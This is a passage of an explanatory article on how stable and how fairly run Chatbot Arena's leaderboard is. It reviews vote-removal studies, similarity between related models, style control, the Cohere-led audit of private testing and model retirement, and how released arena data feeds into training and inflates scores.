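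The estimate in step 3 depends largely on how surprising each vote was. If the scores give a model a 90% chance of winning, a win raises its score in proportion to 10%, while a loss lowers it in proportion to 90%. One loss therefore cancels about nine wins, so the search tends to find upsets.

Huang and colleagues confirmed every reversal they report by recalculating the ranking without the removed votes. Their search can miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would cause the same reversal, so the true minimum may be lower than the number they found.

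In the 55k preference set, removing two votes was enough to change first place. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 was narrowly ahead of the November 2023 version, which had lost one battle to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and another to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Without those two losses, the November version came first. A shortage of votes doesn't explain the change, since the November version had been in more battles than any other model in the set. Removing three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

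The 55k set includes the text, so the researchers could read the two battles. They also showed the battles to GPT-5.1, which judged that a typical user would have voted the other way. The votes aren't necessarily mistakes, since some people have unusual tastes. Deleting votes because they differ from an AI judge's predictions would bias the ranking towards that judge.

| Data | Who decided the winner | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Share removed |
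|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 55k set | Users | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game result | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| VisionArena | Users | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Web-development arena | Users | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| Men's professional tennis | Match result | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
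| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

MT-bench's ranking was much harder to change than the arenas' rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because MT-bench has expert judges and carefully written questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking from an AI judge was also fairly stable. MT-bench also compares only six models, so it has an average of 224 expert votes per pair, while the 55k set has 64 models and an average of 29 votes per pair.

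Sports results give context for the arena figures. Removing 17 of nearly 110,000 basketball games changes which team ranks first, yet few people would call basketball results meaningless. In tennis, removing only six matches changes the top rank, though those six are a far larger percentage of the total.

These percentages are hard to compare because they tend to fall as a dataset grows. With 10,000 votes between two models, a result of 5,100 to 4,900 is just large enough to be statistically significant, and removing 201 of the leader's wins, or 2% of the votes, reverses it. With a million votes, a significant lead can be as small as 501,000 to 499,000, and removing 2,001 wins, or 0.2% of the votes, reverses it. A statistically significant lead can therefore disappear when someone removes a tiny, carefully chosen share of the votes.

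Huang and colleagues found cases in the arenas where the margins of error left one model alone in first place, but removing a small share of the votes ended its sole lead. Margins of error describe how much scores would vary by chance, so they don't account for the removal of votes chosen for having the largest effect on the ranking.

The study shows that first place in the 55k set was effectively a tie. It doesn't overturn the ranking, since it gives no good reason to exclude the two votes, but the lead was so small that a reasonable change to Arena's filters could have reversed the order of the two versions of GPT-4. Huang and colleagues recommend that arenas ask voters how confident they are, so that a ranking could give less weight to casual votes.

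### Reversing votes and removing models

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) ran a similar search on seven datasets and also tried other changes. Reversing a vote usually has a larger effect than removing it, because the loser gains a win and the winner loses one. Changing first place took three reversals in the 55k set and 46 in MT-bench.

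Another team needed to remove five votes to change first place in the 55k set, whereas Huang and colleagues needed to remove two. For the web-development arena, the other team needed 179 removals and Huang and colleagues needed 18. Neither search guarantees the smallest possible set, and the two teams may have treated ties differently, so the exact counts matter less than the general finding that closely ranked models can easily change places.

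Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their 95% intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. They tested one boundary in each dataset. In the 55k set, it was between 22nd and 23rd place, where removing two votes changed the order and removing 19 separated the intervals. In the web-development arena, the numbers were 3 and 342. Nineteen is still a small share of the 57,477 votes in the 55k set, but the result concerns two mid-ranked models and doesn't mean that 19 removals could produce a clear new leader.

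The order as a whole was very stable. When the researchers reversed 30 votes in the 55k set, chosen to disrupt it most, agreement with the original ranking (Kendall's τ) fell from 1 to about 0.985. This means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. Removing 30 votes changed the order of about six pairs, and 30 random changes had almost no effect. By this measure, the 55k set was slightly more stable than MT-bench.

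Removing a whole model had a larger effect. Taking out the most influential model in the 55k set, along with the 6% of votes that involved it, changed the rank of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. A model compared with many others links their scores, which become less certain without it. Arena reduces this risk by still counting a retired model's past battles after it disappears from the leaderboard.

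These results are reassuring for a buyer choosing between models ranked 3rd and 40th, but they matter more to a company that wants to advertise first place with a two-point lead.

### Votes between similar models

Every ranking discussed so far assumes that one score per model fixes the odds for every pair. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on the August 2024 vote log by adding a multiplier, k, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

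log-odds that A beats B = k × (A's strength − B's strength)

The multiplier k is set at 1 for unrelated models. A higher k means that the stronger model wins more often than the scores predict. For two versions of the same model, k was 1.37, which raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. It was lower for less closely related models.

For example, the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3 met in 7,797 battles that did not end in a tie. Their results against other models implied that the larger one should win 60.3% of the time, a gap of about 73 rating points. It won 64.7% of the time, a gap of about 105 points. With this many battles, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who relied on the implied figure to decide whether the larger model was worth its extra cost would have underestimated its advantage.

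Economists predicted this kind of result long before chatbots. In 1960, Gérard Debreu gave the example of people choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music. People choose between different pieces largely by taste, but two recordings of one piece differ only in a few details, so the better one wins more reliably. The same may be true of two versions of a chatbot, because their answers share the same habits and the vote depends on the remaining differences.

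The same idea explains the size of the multiplier. Suppose that the appeal of an answer is the model's strength plus some luck that depends on the prompt and the voter. If a prompt suits one version of a model, it probably suits the other, so part of the luck cancels out when they meet. If ρ is the correlation between their luck, and unrelated models have none in common, then

k = 1 / √(1 − ρ)

A multiplier of 1.37 implies a correlation of about 0.47.

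The table gives the multipliers under two ways of handling ties, and from the newer, smaller release.

| Relationship between the models | 2024 log, ties dropped | 2024 log, ties as half wins | 140k set, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

About 44% of votes between two versions of a model were ties, compared with 35% for unrelated models, so voters often saw little difference between versions but were quite consistent when they did choose. The multiplier for versions is 1.37 among votes where the user picked a winner, but it falls to 1.19 when each tie counts as half a win for both sides, as it does in Arena's scoring. The lower figure is the better guide to how far Arena's published scores are off.

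Unrelated models released within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, almost exactly what the scores predict, so release timing alone does not explain the effect.

The 140k set gives weaker support because it has a thirteenth as many votes. All three multipliers are above 1, and together they differ from 1 by more than chance would explain. But when Bakshi and colleagues kept only pairs with at least 50 non-tied votes, the margin of error for each relationship reached 1 or came very close to it. The newer data are consistent with the earlier finding but don't establish how large the effect is for newer models.

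The vote log was enough to discover the effect, since related models can be identified by their names. To look for the cause, Bakshi and colleagues needed the models' answers, so they used the two preference sets that include text and measured how similar each pair of models was in wording, formatting and meaning. They measured similarity in wording by counting the words that two answers share, giving rare words more weight.

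In the 140k set, similar wording predicted the effect well, and knowing that two models were related added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for wording. In the older 100k set, formatting was the best predictor, and the family relationship still added some information. In both sets, similar wording or formatting predicted the effect better than similar meaning did. These are correlations, and related models share training data and methods as well as a writing style, so wording may be only part of the cause.

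Correcting for family relationships between models hardly changed the 2024 leaderboard. Models moved 2.2 points on average, none moved more than 8, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and those votes largely determine the scores. The study therefore confirms the order of the ranking, and the only error it finds is in the odds the ranking implies between closely related models.

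Those odds still matter to a lab that wants to know whether its new version is an improvement. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes would measure the win rate between two related models to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents leave an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many there are. In the 55k set, for example, battles with much weaker models decided the order of the two leading versions of GPT-4. A vote log lets outsiders look up how two models did against each other.

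Arena could add the multipliers to its formula, but the case for doing so is weak. When Bakshi and colleagues learned a correction from the 2024 log and applied it to the 140k set, they found no clear improvement in predicted win rates. Publishing direct results for related models would be simpler and would not depend on a correction that may go out of date.

### Separating style from substance

In August 2024, many people were surprised that the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high in Chatbot Arena and Claude so low. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang suspected that users were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. They tested this with a regression, a standard way to estimate how much each of several factors contributes to a result.

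Their method adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists:

log-odds that A beats B = (A's strength − B's strength) + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each c is the effect of that feature on votes. The computer estimates the effects and the models' strengths together, from the same votes. For length,

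z = (A's tokens − B's tokens) / (A's tokens + B's tokens)

Dividing by the total length keeps small differences between long answers from counting too much. A 20-token difference gives a z of about 0.02 when the answers are 500 and 520 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 20 and 40 tokens long.

For two letters of 310 and 140 tokens, z is 0.38. If the effect of length were 0.5 (an invented figure), the longer letter would gain 0.19 in log-odds, and two equally strong models would split the votes about 55 to 45 in its favour. The regression attributes that advantage to length, so the model that wrote more doesn't get a higher score for it.

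Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. When the formula included all four, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B moved up to third.

These changes are much larger than any in the similar-models study, but they don't show that the original ranking was wrong. The plain ranking measures which answers people vote for, while style control estimates which models would win if their answers had the same length and formatting. A company whose customers like long answers might reasonably prefer the plain ranking, but someone looking for correct code would probably learn more from the adjusted one.

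The adjustment can also remove too much. An answer may be longer because it explains the reasoning, and a user may vote for it because the explanation is good. The regression would then attribute part of the model's quality to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly. Until someone runs them, the adjusted scores are useful alongside the plain ones but shouldn't replace them.

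Li and colleagues released their votes with the style counts attached, so anyone can rerun the regression without the text. But this works only for features they counted in advance. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, because newer models had become more expressive.

The effects of style also differ between arenas. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that they are fairly stable over time for ordinary chat. LMArena found a different pattern for models that search the web, and in August 2025 it made the ranking without style adjustment the default while it studied the question. An outsider who applied the chat adjustment to search votes could therefore correct for the wrong style effects.

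In July 2026, Arena introduced an adjustment for factual accuracy. It goes further than style control because it requires checking the claims in the answers.

### One format for many datasets

Much of the work in a reanalysis is preparing the data, because each operator names its columns and records its results differently. Stanford AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* is meant to reduce that work. It holds 92.1 million responses from 781 AI systems on 270 tests in a common format, with software for analysing them.

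Stanford AIMS calls the format a response matrix. It is a table with a row for each AI system and a column for each question. Each cell holds the system's score on that question, or is empty if the system was not given the question. A researcher can write one program to look for faulty questions and run it on hundreds of tests.

Arena votes fit this format badly. Different models rarely answer the same prompt, so the Stanford AIMS Lab uses a row for each pair of models in the 140k set. The results in one column come from unrelated prompts, so a researcher can compare how pairs of models did overall but can't tell which prompts were difficult for most models.

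The conversion also loses some detail because the lab gives "both bad" the same value as a loss. Someone who reads each value as one model's result could mistake a vote against both answers for a win by the other model. The labels in the original file are the ones to use for fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

Duplicate votes are another risk. The entry for Stanford AIMS's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a method that ranks models separately for each prompt, lists the same 128,287 items and 53 models as the entry for the 140k set, so the two almost certainly contain the same votes. Pooling them would count every vote twice, which would make the margins of error about 30% too narrow and make some ties look like clear leads.

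The collection is most useful for finding human judgements outside Arena, such as PRISM and SciArena. In one newer set, physicians compared how GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the medical service OpenEvidence answered 620 real clinical questions. They worked in their own specialties and didn't know which system had written each answer. All three general-purpose models are newer than any in Arena's public votes. With only 620 questions, a few judgements could easily decide the order of two close systems, and running the vote-removal search would quickly show whether they do.

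## What released data can and cannot show about how an arena is run

Recomputing a ranking tests what an arena does with its votes. The operator also makes decisions before anyone votes, such as which models to show, how often to show them, how many unreleased versions a company can try and when to retire an old model. According to Arena's policy page as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, anyone can audit the leaderboard with the open code and the fraction of data that Arena releases.

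The best test of this is the audit that Singh, Nan and colleagues published in April 2025 and presented that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Some of them work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the site. By their account, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the study began when they noticed that the site seemed to show Cohere's Aya Expanse model less often than proprietary models. They asked the organisers why and learned that some companies were privately testing several versions. Cohere's position gave them both a motive to find fault and records that other outsiders didn't have.

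### Where each finding came from

| Finding | Evidence | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's share of the site's traffic | 14,300 leaderboard entries, January 2024 to April 2025 | Yes |
| 205 models that had almost stopped appearing | The same entries and Arena's list of retired models | Yes |
| Changes in users' languages | About 2 million public votes and 43,729 battles that Arena gave Cohere | Only to August 2024 |
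| Unreleased models that each company tested | 5,864 battles that the researchers' script ran on the site | No |
| How often the site showed each model | The same 5,864 battles | No |
| How often users repeated prompts | 197,217 prompts that the site sent to Cohere's models | No |
| Different scores for identical models | Cohere's own submissions | No |
| Gain from testing many versions | Simulation | Needs no data |

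The public records were enough to work out who received the most data and which models had gradually stopped appearing on the site, but they contained almost nothing about private testing, the practice that drew the most attention.

### What the public records showed

A company's share of the data is the percentage of the site's requests to AI models that went to that company's models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Because every prompt goes to two models, OpenAI could have seen up to 41% of all prompts.

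These estimates make access to data look more equal than it was, for two reasons. The leaderboard entries leave out private tests, so the estimates probably understate the share of any company that ran many of them. The estimates also count a request to an open-weight model as data for its maker, but the maker may never see the prompt if another company hosts the model.

LMArena objected to a different figure, that open-source models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The difference came mostly from definitions. Singh and colleagues counted only models under the most permissive licences as open source and put models such as Llama and Gemma in a separate open-weight group. The two groups together make up 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure. The remaining 61.4% of the data went to proprietary models.

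The leaderboard entries also showed that 205 of 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues called the 205 models "silently deprecated", but some of them were probably among the 47, since the two groups add up to more than 243. If all 47 were among the 205, Arena had retired 158 models without announcing it.

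Singh and colleagues also found that nearly nine in ten open models were inactive, compared with eight in ten proprietary ones, a fairly small difference. An arena with a limited number of votes can't keep testing every old model, so the stronger complaint is that developers and readers weren't told that models had been retired. LMArena did not dispute the number in its reply, and promised to mark retired models clearly.

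Retirement can also make a score out of date. In one of the audit's simulations, model B beats model D in 90% of battles on one kind of task but 20% on another. If the arena retires D just before users switch to the second kind, D's score still reflects the first kind, on which it did worse. In the simulation, this changed the ranking of the other models too.

Real users' prompts also change, though less abruptly. The share written in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The public votes show this trend only until August 2024, and the figures for later months come from battles that Arena gave Cohere. A multilingual model retired in 2023 might therefore rank higher today than its old score implies.

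### Models missing from the released data

Arena appears to remove battles with unreleased models before it publishes votes or leaderboard entries, so no one could have counted the private tests by reanalyzing those files.

The researchers instead wrote a script that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025. The script asked both models which models they were and who had trained them, then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is. It voted only for ties. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script's votes should not have affected the ranking.

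On the main text arena, the script found 27 unreleased models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. A smaller search of the vision arena found 16 more from Meta. Singh and colleagues wrote in their summary that they saw up to 27 Meta models in a single month, but that count covers all three months. One of Meta's models then appeared on the public leaderboard in second place.

The main weakness is that the researchers relied on each model's description of itself. Anyone can build on Meta's Llama models, and the resulting model may still identify itself as Llama. Seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta, called unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, gave only 18 identifying answers between them. Without those seven, Meta would still have tested 20, twice as many as Google. The script also missed models it never encountered and could not identify the makers of 14 others.

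LMArena did not include the count of 27 in its list of factual errors. It objected to the charge of favouritism, pointing out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as it had helped OpenAI or xAI test. The script had found six of Cohere's models by the end of March, so it may have missed some.

LMArena also replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state in a future version of the rules that every company could test multiple models, which suggests that the existing rules were not clear about this. The audit found no private tests by academic labs, which may not have known about the option or may have had few versions to test.

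On the public leaderboard, a Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took first place a day later. Google could hardly have developed a new model in a week, so it had probably been testing several at once. An outsider could suspect this from the dates but couldn't tell how many models Google had tried.

The script also measured how often the site chose each model. On 31 January, an unreleased Google model called enigma appeared in 52 of 152 battles, or 34%. The highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was five of 151, or 3.3%. Singh and colleagues compared each company's busiest model on its busiest day, which raises the figures for companies with more models and exaggerates the differences. Even so, the difference between 52 and five is too large to attribute to chance.

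LMArena's explanation was that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. Under its May 2025 policy, a new model had a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, and 1 after that. Models in the top ten had a weight of 3. These rules don't obviously explain the difference between Google's model and Reka's, because both were unreleased and should have counted as new, though Reka's may already have had its 3,000 votes.

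Arena's reweighting keeps a model from gaining points merely by appearing often, but its maker still receives more prompts and its score has a narrower margin of error. The audit cites Cohere's own records, which show that Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one private model and 19.4% with three.

### What repeated testing does to a score

If a company tests several versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, some of that score may be luck. To test this, Cohere submitted the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names in March 2025. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them.

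LMArena replied that the intervals overlapped and complained that Singh and colleagues had left them out. The revised paper includes them. Each score has a margin of about 20 points either way, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. LMArena is right that this is ordinary noise, but a company that can choose which score to keep can benefit from it.

Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. The 38-point gap is harder to explain by chance. Cohere had rated both as good candidates for release in its own tests, so it could have used the arena scores to choose which one to release.

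To estimate the gain from testing more versions, the audit uses this approximation:

expected gain ≈ √(s² + e²) × √(2 ln N)

N is the number of versions, s is the spread in their true scores, and e is the random error in each measured score. With 3,000 votes per version, e is about 6.3 points. If the versions are identical, s is zero, but testing 50 of them should still raise the best measured score by about 18 points.

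LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. The audit's estimate is higher, partly because its formula overstates the gain when there are so few versions. The average maximum of 50 random draws is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, but the formula gives 2.8. Using 2.25 lowers the audit's estimate to about 14 points.

The gain is much larger if the versions really differ, but it then depends on a spread that outsiders don't know. The revised paper reports conflicting gains from its simulation: about 100 points for ten versions in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text and appendix. These gains would require total spreads of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. The larger gain is probably left over from the paper's first version, since LMArena had objected to a claim of "100+ points".

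LMArena objected more broadly that the researchers had chosen the spread themselves, so the simulation measured nothing about the real site. This is a good reason not to quote either figure as a finding. The abstract of the NeurIPS version omits both figures and keeps the count of 27 model versions, but doesn't name Meta.

LMArena also argued that any large gain must come from a better model. The formula partly supports this. If the true spread is 20 points and the random error is 6.3, about nine tenths of the gain comes from real differences between versions and would remain after any number of new votes. The score is then a fair estimate of how much arena users will like the released model.

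Ranks compare companies less fairly when one company tries 27 versions and another tries one, because they then partly reflect the number of attempts. The chosen version's extra appeal to voters may also come from style, as it did with Llama 4. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response, on Twitter, didn't address this kind of selection. He wanted a footnote beside each top model with the number of versions its maker had tested and the scores of those it didn't release. Nobody can work these out from the released votes.

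### What Arena changed

In May 2025, LMArena began marking a new model's score as provisional if more than ten models had been in private testing at once. The label stayed until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. If LMArena keeps the test votes in the calculation, a model with 3,000 test votes and 2,000 later ones still has three fifths of the original luck in its score, or about 7 of LMArena's 11 points.

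The rule now covers more models but is less specific. Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has "enough" new votes. The table compares the audit's five recommendations with Arena's rules in October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Arena gives the results for unreleased models privately to their developer |
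| Set a public limit on private versions | No fixed limit, only the site's capacity |
| Retire the weakest 30% of each group of open and proprietary models | Arena can retire models that are unavailable, outdated or worse value than others |
| Show pairs more often when the result is uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List retired models | Arena has kept a public list since June 2025 |

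Arena clearly adopted only the last one. Its description of sampling has also become vaguer. In April 2026, Arena still cited extra battles for new and leading models as an example of its adjustments, but the October page has no example.

Arena sees its private tests as a form of openness. Companies try many versions before a launch anyway, and Arena argues that testing them in public gives users a say in which ones move forward. Users can try these models, but they don't learn how the rejected versions scored or why the company dropped them.

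### Reading the answers behind the votes

The Llama 4 dispute shows what released text can add. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that had done so well on the site differed from the one Meta released. When the site published the roughly 2,000 battles, it blamed Meta for not being clearer about the customised version, as Willison recorded, and added the public version to the arena.

Readers of those battles could see long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. In one case Surge AI describes, someone asked the model for the time and got an answer with bullet points, bold text and emoji that avoided the question. A vote log would have shown only that people liked the model. Counts of length and formatting would have shown part of the reason, but probably not that the answer was useless.

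The battles couldn't show how many other versions Meta had tried or whether the released model was the same as the one in the battles. Checking for a match requires sending the same prompts to both models. Arena now requires companies that launch a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and it removes the model from the ranking if it finds a difference.

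Surge AI also judged 500 of the votes again and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the voter chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan has only about 54% of the area. In another, the voter chose an answer that misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz* over one that placed it correctly.

These are real mistakes, but the 52% is hard to interpret. If Surge AI counted only wins and losses, it would have disagreed with random votes half the time, so by its standard the users did no better than chance. If it also counted ties and "both bad" votes as separate choices, the users did much better than chance. Surge AI doesn't explain in its post how it handled ties, how it picked the 500 votes or how many people judged each one.

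Some disagreement is normal even among specialists, as OpenAI found with GDPval. Surge AI claims that users spend two seconds on a vote, but gives no measurements.

Surge AI sells human annotation to AI developers, so it gains if they lose faith in free votes from the public. That is a reason to want to see its judgements, though it doesn't make them wrong. The post discusses two of the 500, and Surge AI does not appear to have published the rest. With a list of vote codes and verdicts, anyone could read the same battles and decide whether Surge AI or the voters were right.

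### When researchers have only the scores

Missing votes also limit research unrelated to misconduct. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the choice of anchor, the fixed opponent in tests such as Arena-Hard, affects the ranking.

One study had five AI judges compare every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts from Arena-Hard's second version, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. It then used each model in turn as the anchor, the one model that all the others are compared against, and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the ranking from all pairs. It also compared the anchor-based rankings with human preferences, using Arena's published scores because the battle data weren't available.

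Very strong and very weak models made poor anchors. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts did little to rank the other models. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the anchor-based rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.90 with the ranking from all pairs, but only 0.48 with the human ranking. Agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.32 with o3 as the anchor to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B.

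It is hard to tell from the scores alone why agreement with people was so much lower. The AI judge may favor different responses than human voters do. But the two rankings also cover different prompts. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult questions and 250 creative writing requests, while Arena's overall scores include everything its users ask. With the individual votes, Don-Yehiya and colleagues could have built a human ranking from the same mix of prompts as Arena-Hard. If agreement had stayed low, they could have attributed more of the gap to the judge.

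The July 2025 release could support part of this check, since it includes votes on o3 and labels for hard and creative prompts, but it doesn't contain all the votes behind the scores that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used. They published about 900,000 of their own AI judgements, so outsiders can check the AI side of the comparison in much more detail than the human side.

### What the public records leave out

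The table lists the main questions about how the site is run that Arena's open code, past votes and leaderboard history can't answer.

| Question | What would answer it | Does it need users' text? |
|---|---|---|
| How many unreleased versions did each company test, and how did they score? | A list of versions under code names, with scores and vote counts | No |
| Is the model on sale the same as the one tested? | Access to both models | No |
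| How often does the site show each model, including unreleased ones? | Daily battle counts | No |
| Which votes did Arena discard, and would keeping them change the ranking? | The discarded votes, with a reason for each | No |
| How often do people repeat prompts? | A code for each prompt, before Arena removes duplicates | Only for prompts that are similar but not identical |
| Did anyone organise votes for a model? | Times, anonymous user codes and the discarded votes | No, but the records could reveal a user's habits |
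| What data did each company receive? | A record of each transfer | No |
| Would careful readers agree with recent votes? | Recent prompts and answers | Yes |

Singh and colleagues could not investigate organised voting, even with Cohere's private records, because Arena had already removed suspicious votes from the files it shared. They suggested that Arena publish its records on testing, retirement and sampling each quarter, covering the previous quarter. Most models would have launched by then, so the delay would protect companies' plans reasonably well.

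Companies may still object to publishing the scores of versions they rejected, and some might stop testing on the site. Arena could start by publishing the number of versions tested and the number of votes each received. If Meta's 27 versions had 3,000 votes each, for example, a reader could work out that luck might have raised the best score by up to about 13 points.

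## How released data enters training and what it does to scores

The licence on Arena's 140k set lets anyone train on it, and developers do. *mR3* (2025) describes multilingual reward models trained partly on that set and partly on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference. Many publishers of votes hoped for this use.

Training on a released file can make a model's test score misleading even if the licence permits it, but only if somebody then tests the model on material from that file or something very similar. For example, mR3's sources also include the MMLU test questions in 14 translations. Using them may be legal, but a good result for mR3 on MMLU questions would now be weak evidence of skill.

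*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) contains a milder case. It fits a statistical model of users' tastes to 115,396 battles from the 100k and 140k sets and holds out another 12,921 for testing. It then uses that model to choose which AI system should answer each of 4,916 prompts, but most of those prompts come from the battles used to fit it. The paper discloses this overlap, so readers can discount the result.

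It is hard to trace a single release through some of the largest training collections. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, pooled 40 million preference pairs from over 40 public sources whose licences allowed it, and trained reward models on 26 million of them. They also evaluated Arena's 55k and 100k sets as training data, but that doesn't show whether either set is in the final mix.

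Developers train on prompts as well as votes. For Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, the developers limited WildChat prompts to 35% of the prompts in its preference training (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Li and colleagues had already built a test from WildChat prompts, so the developers may have unintentionally trained Olmo 3 on some of that test's items.

### Imitations and stray copies

A developer can also benefit from released prompts without training on them. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer can use the mix of subjects in arena data to set the proportions of its other training data. It can also take a small sample and have a model write many similar prompts. If users in the sample often ask for shorter letters, the developer can generate 100,000 such requests, which a search for copied text would not connect to the release.

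Test material also spreads by accident. A web crawler may collect a forum post that quotes a question and its answer without the original file's notice to keep them out of training. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other remnants that survive the removal of exact copies, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, and answers that one model wrote and another trained on. A model can therefore pick up test material from another model even if its developer filters carefully.

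Researchers have found many test questions in public training data, as described below. There seems to be no published count of how many of Arena's released battles appear in web crawls, so it is unclear how often arena data enters training this way.

### Three models with different shares of arena data

Singh and colleagues ran the main experiment on how arena data affects a model's scores. They took a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere's Command family and trained three copies to follow instructions, each on about 166,000 examples. Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the three copies' training data. The rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks.

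The researchers tested the copies on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, which an automated pipeline had selected from arena traffic. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the copies on MMLU to see whether any gain extended beyond the arena.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Relative gain | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | – | 66.5% |
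| 30% | 42.7% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 112.3% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of 26.4 percentage points. The often-quoted "112%" is the relative increase.

A relative gain in win rate depends heavily on the opponent. If the copy without arena data had faced a weaker model and won 60% of the time, the same improvement in strength would have raised its win rate to about 83% under the Bradley–Terry formula, a relative gain of only 38%.

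The first 30% of arena data added 19.2 points and the next 40% added 7.2. This fits Dominguez-Olmedo's claim that extra data helps a developer less when they already have plenty, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three models, each trained once.

The experiment doesn't show what caused the gain. The copies may have learned what arena users ask, how stronger models reply, or both. Singh and colleagues report no check for Arena-Hard prompts in the training mix, so some of the gain could be contamination in the strict sense.

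They took the lack of improvement on MMLU as a sign that the gains were specific to the arena. But a model can get much better at writing letters or explaining code without improving on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. Requests from another chat service, such as those in WildChat, would have better tested whether the training helped other users.

As LMArena objected, the 112% gain was measured on a fixed prompt set with an AI judge and no human votes, so it is not a gain on the live leaderboard. An AI judge may reward habits that people don't care about, and live prompts keep changing. Entering all three copies in live battles would have shown whether the gain carried over to the leaderboard.

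Two cases make it likely that arena data affects live rankings, though neither shows how large the effect is for text models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview quoted by Willison that it was "relatively easy" to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick that could be near the top of the arena, but he didn't say what data the team used. Arena itself trained the image model FLUX.2-dev on votes and got it to second place on a live ranking.

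### How far old prompts predict new ones

LMArena objects in part that live prompts are new. Singh and colleagues tested this with 197,217 single-message conversations the site sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing repeated prompts cut the total by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025.

Repeats from one month to the next matter more to a developer who trains on old data. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% if prompts nearly identical in meaning are included. Cohere saw only part of the site's traffic, so the share that recurred anywhere on the site was probably higher.

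Arena's own study, *How Many User Prompts are New?* (Dunlap, Lu and colleagues, April 2025), examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. It counted a prompt as a repeat if its similarity to an earlier one was at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical. About 75% of each day's prompts had no match on any earlier day.

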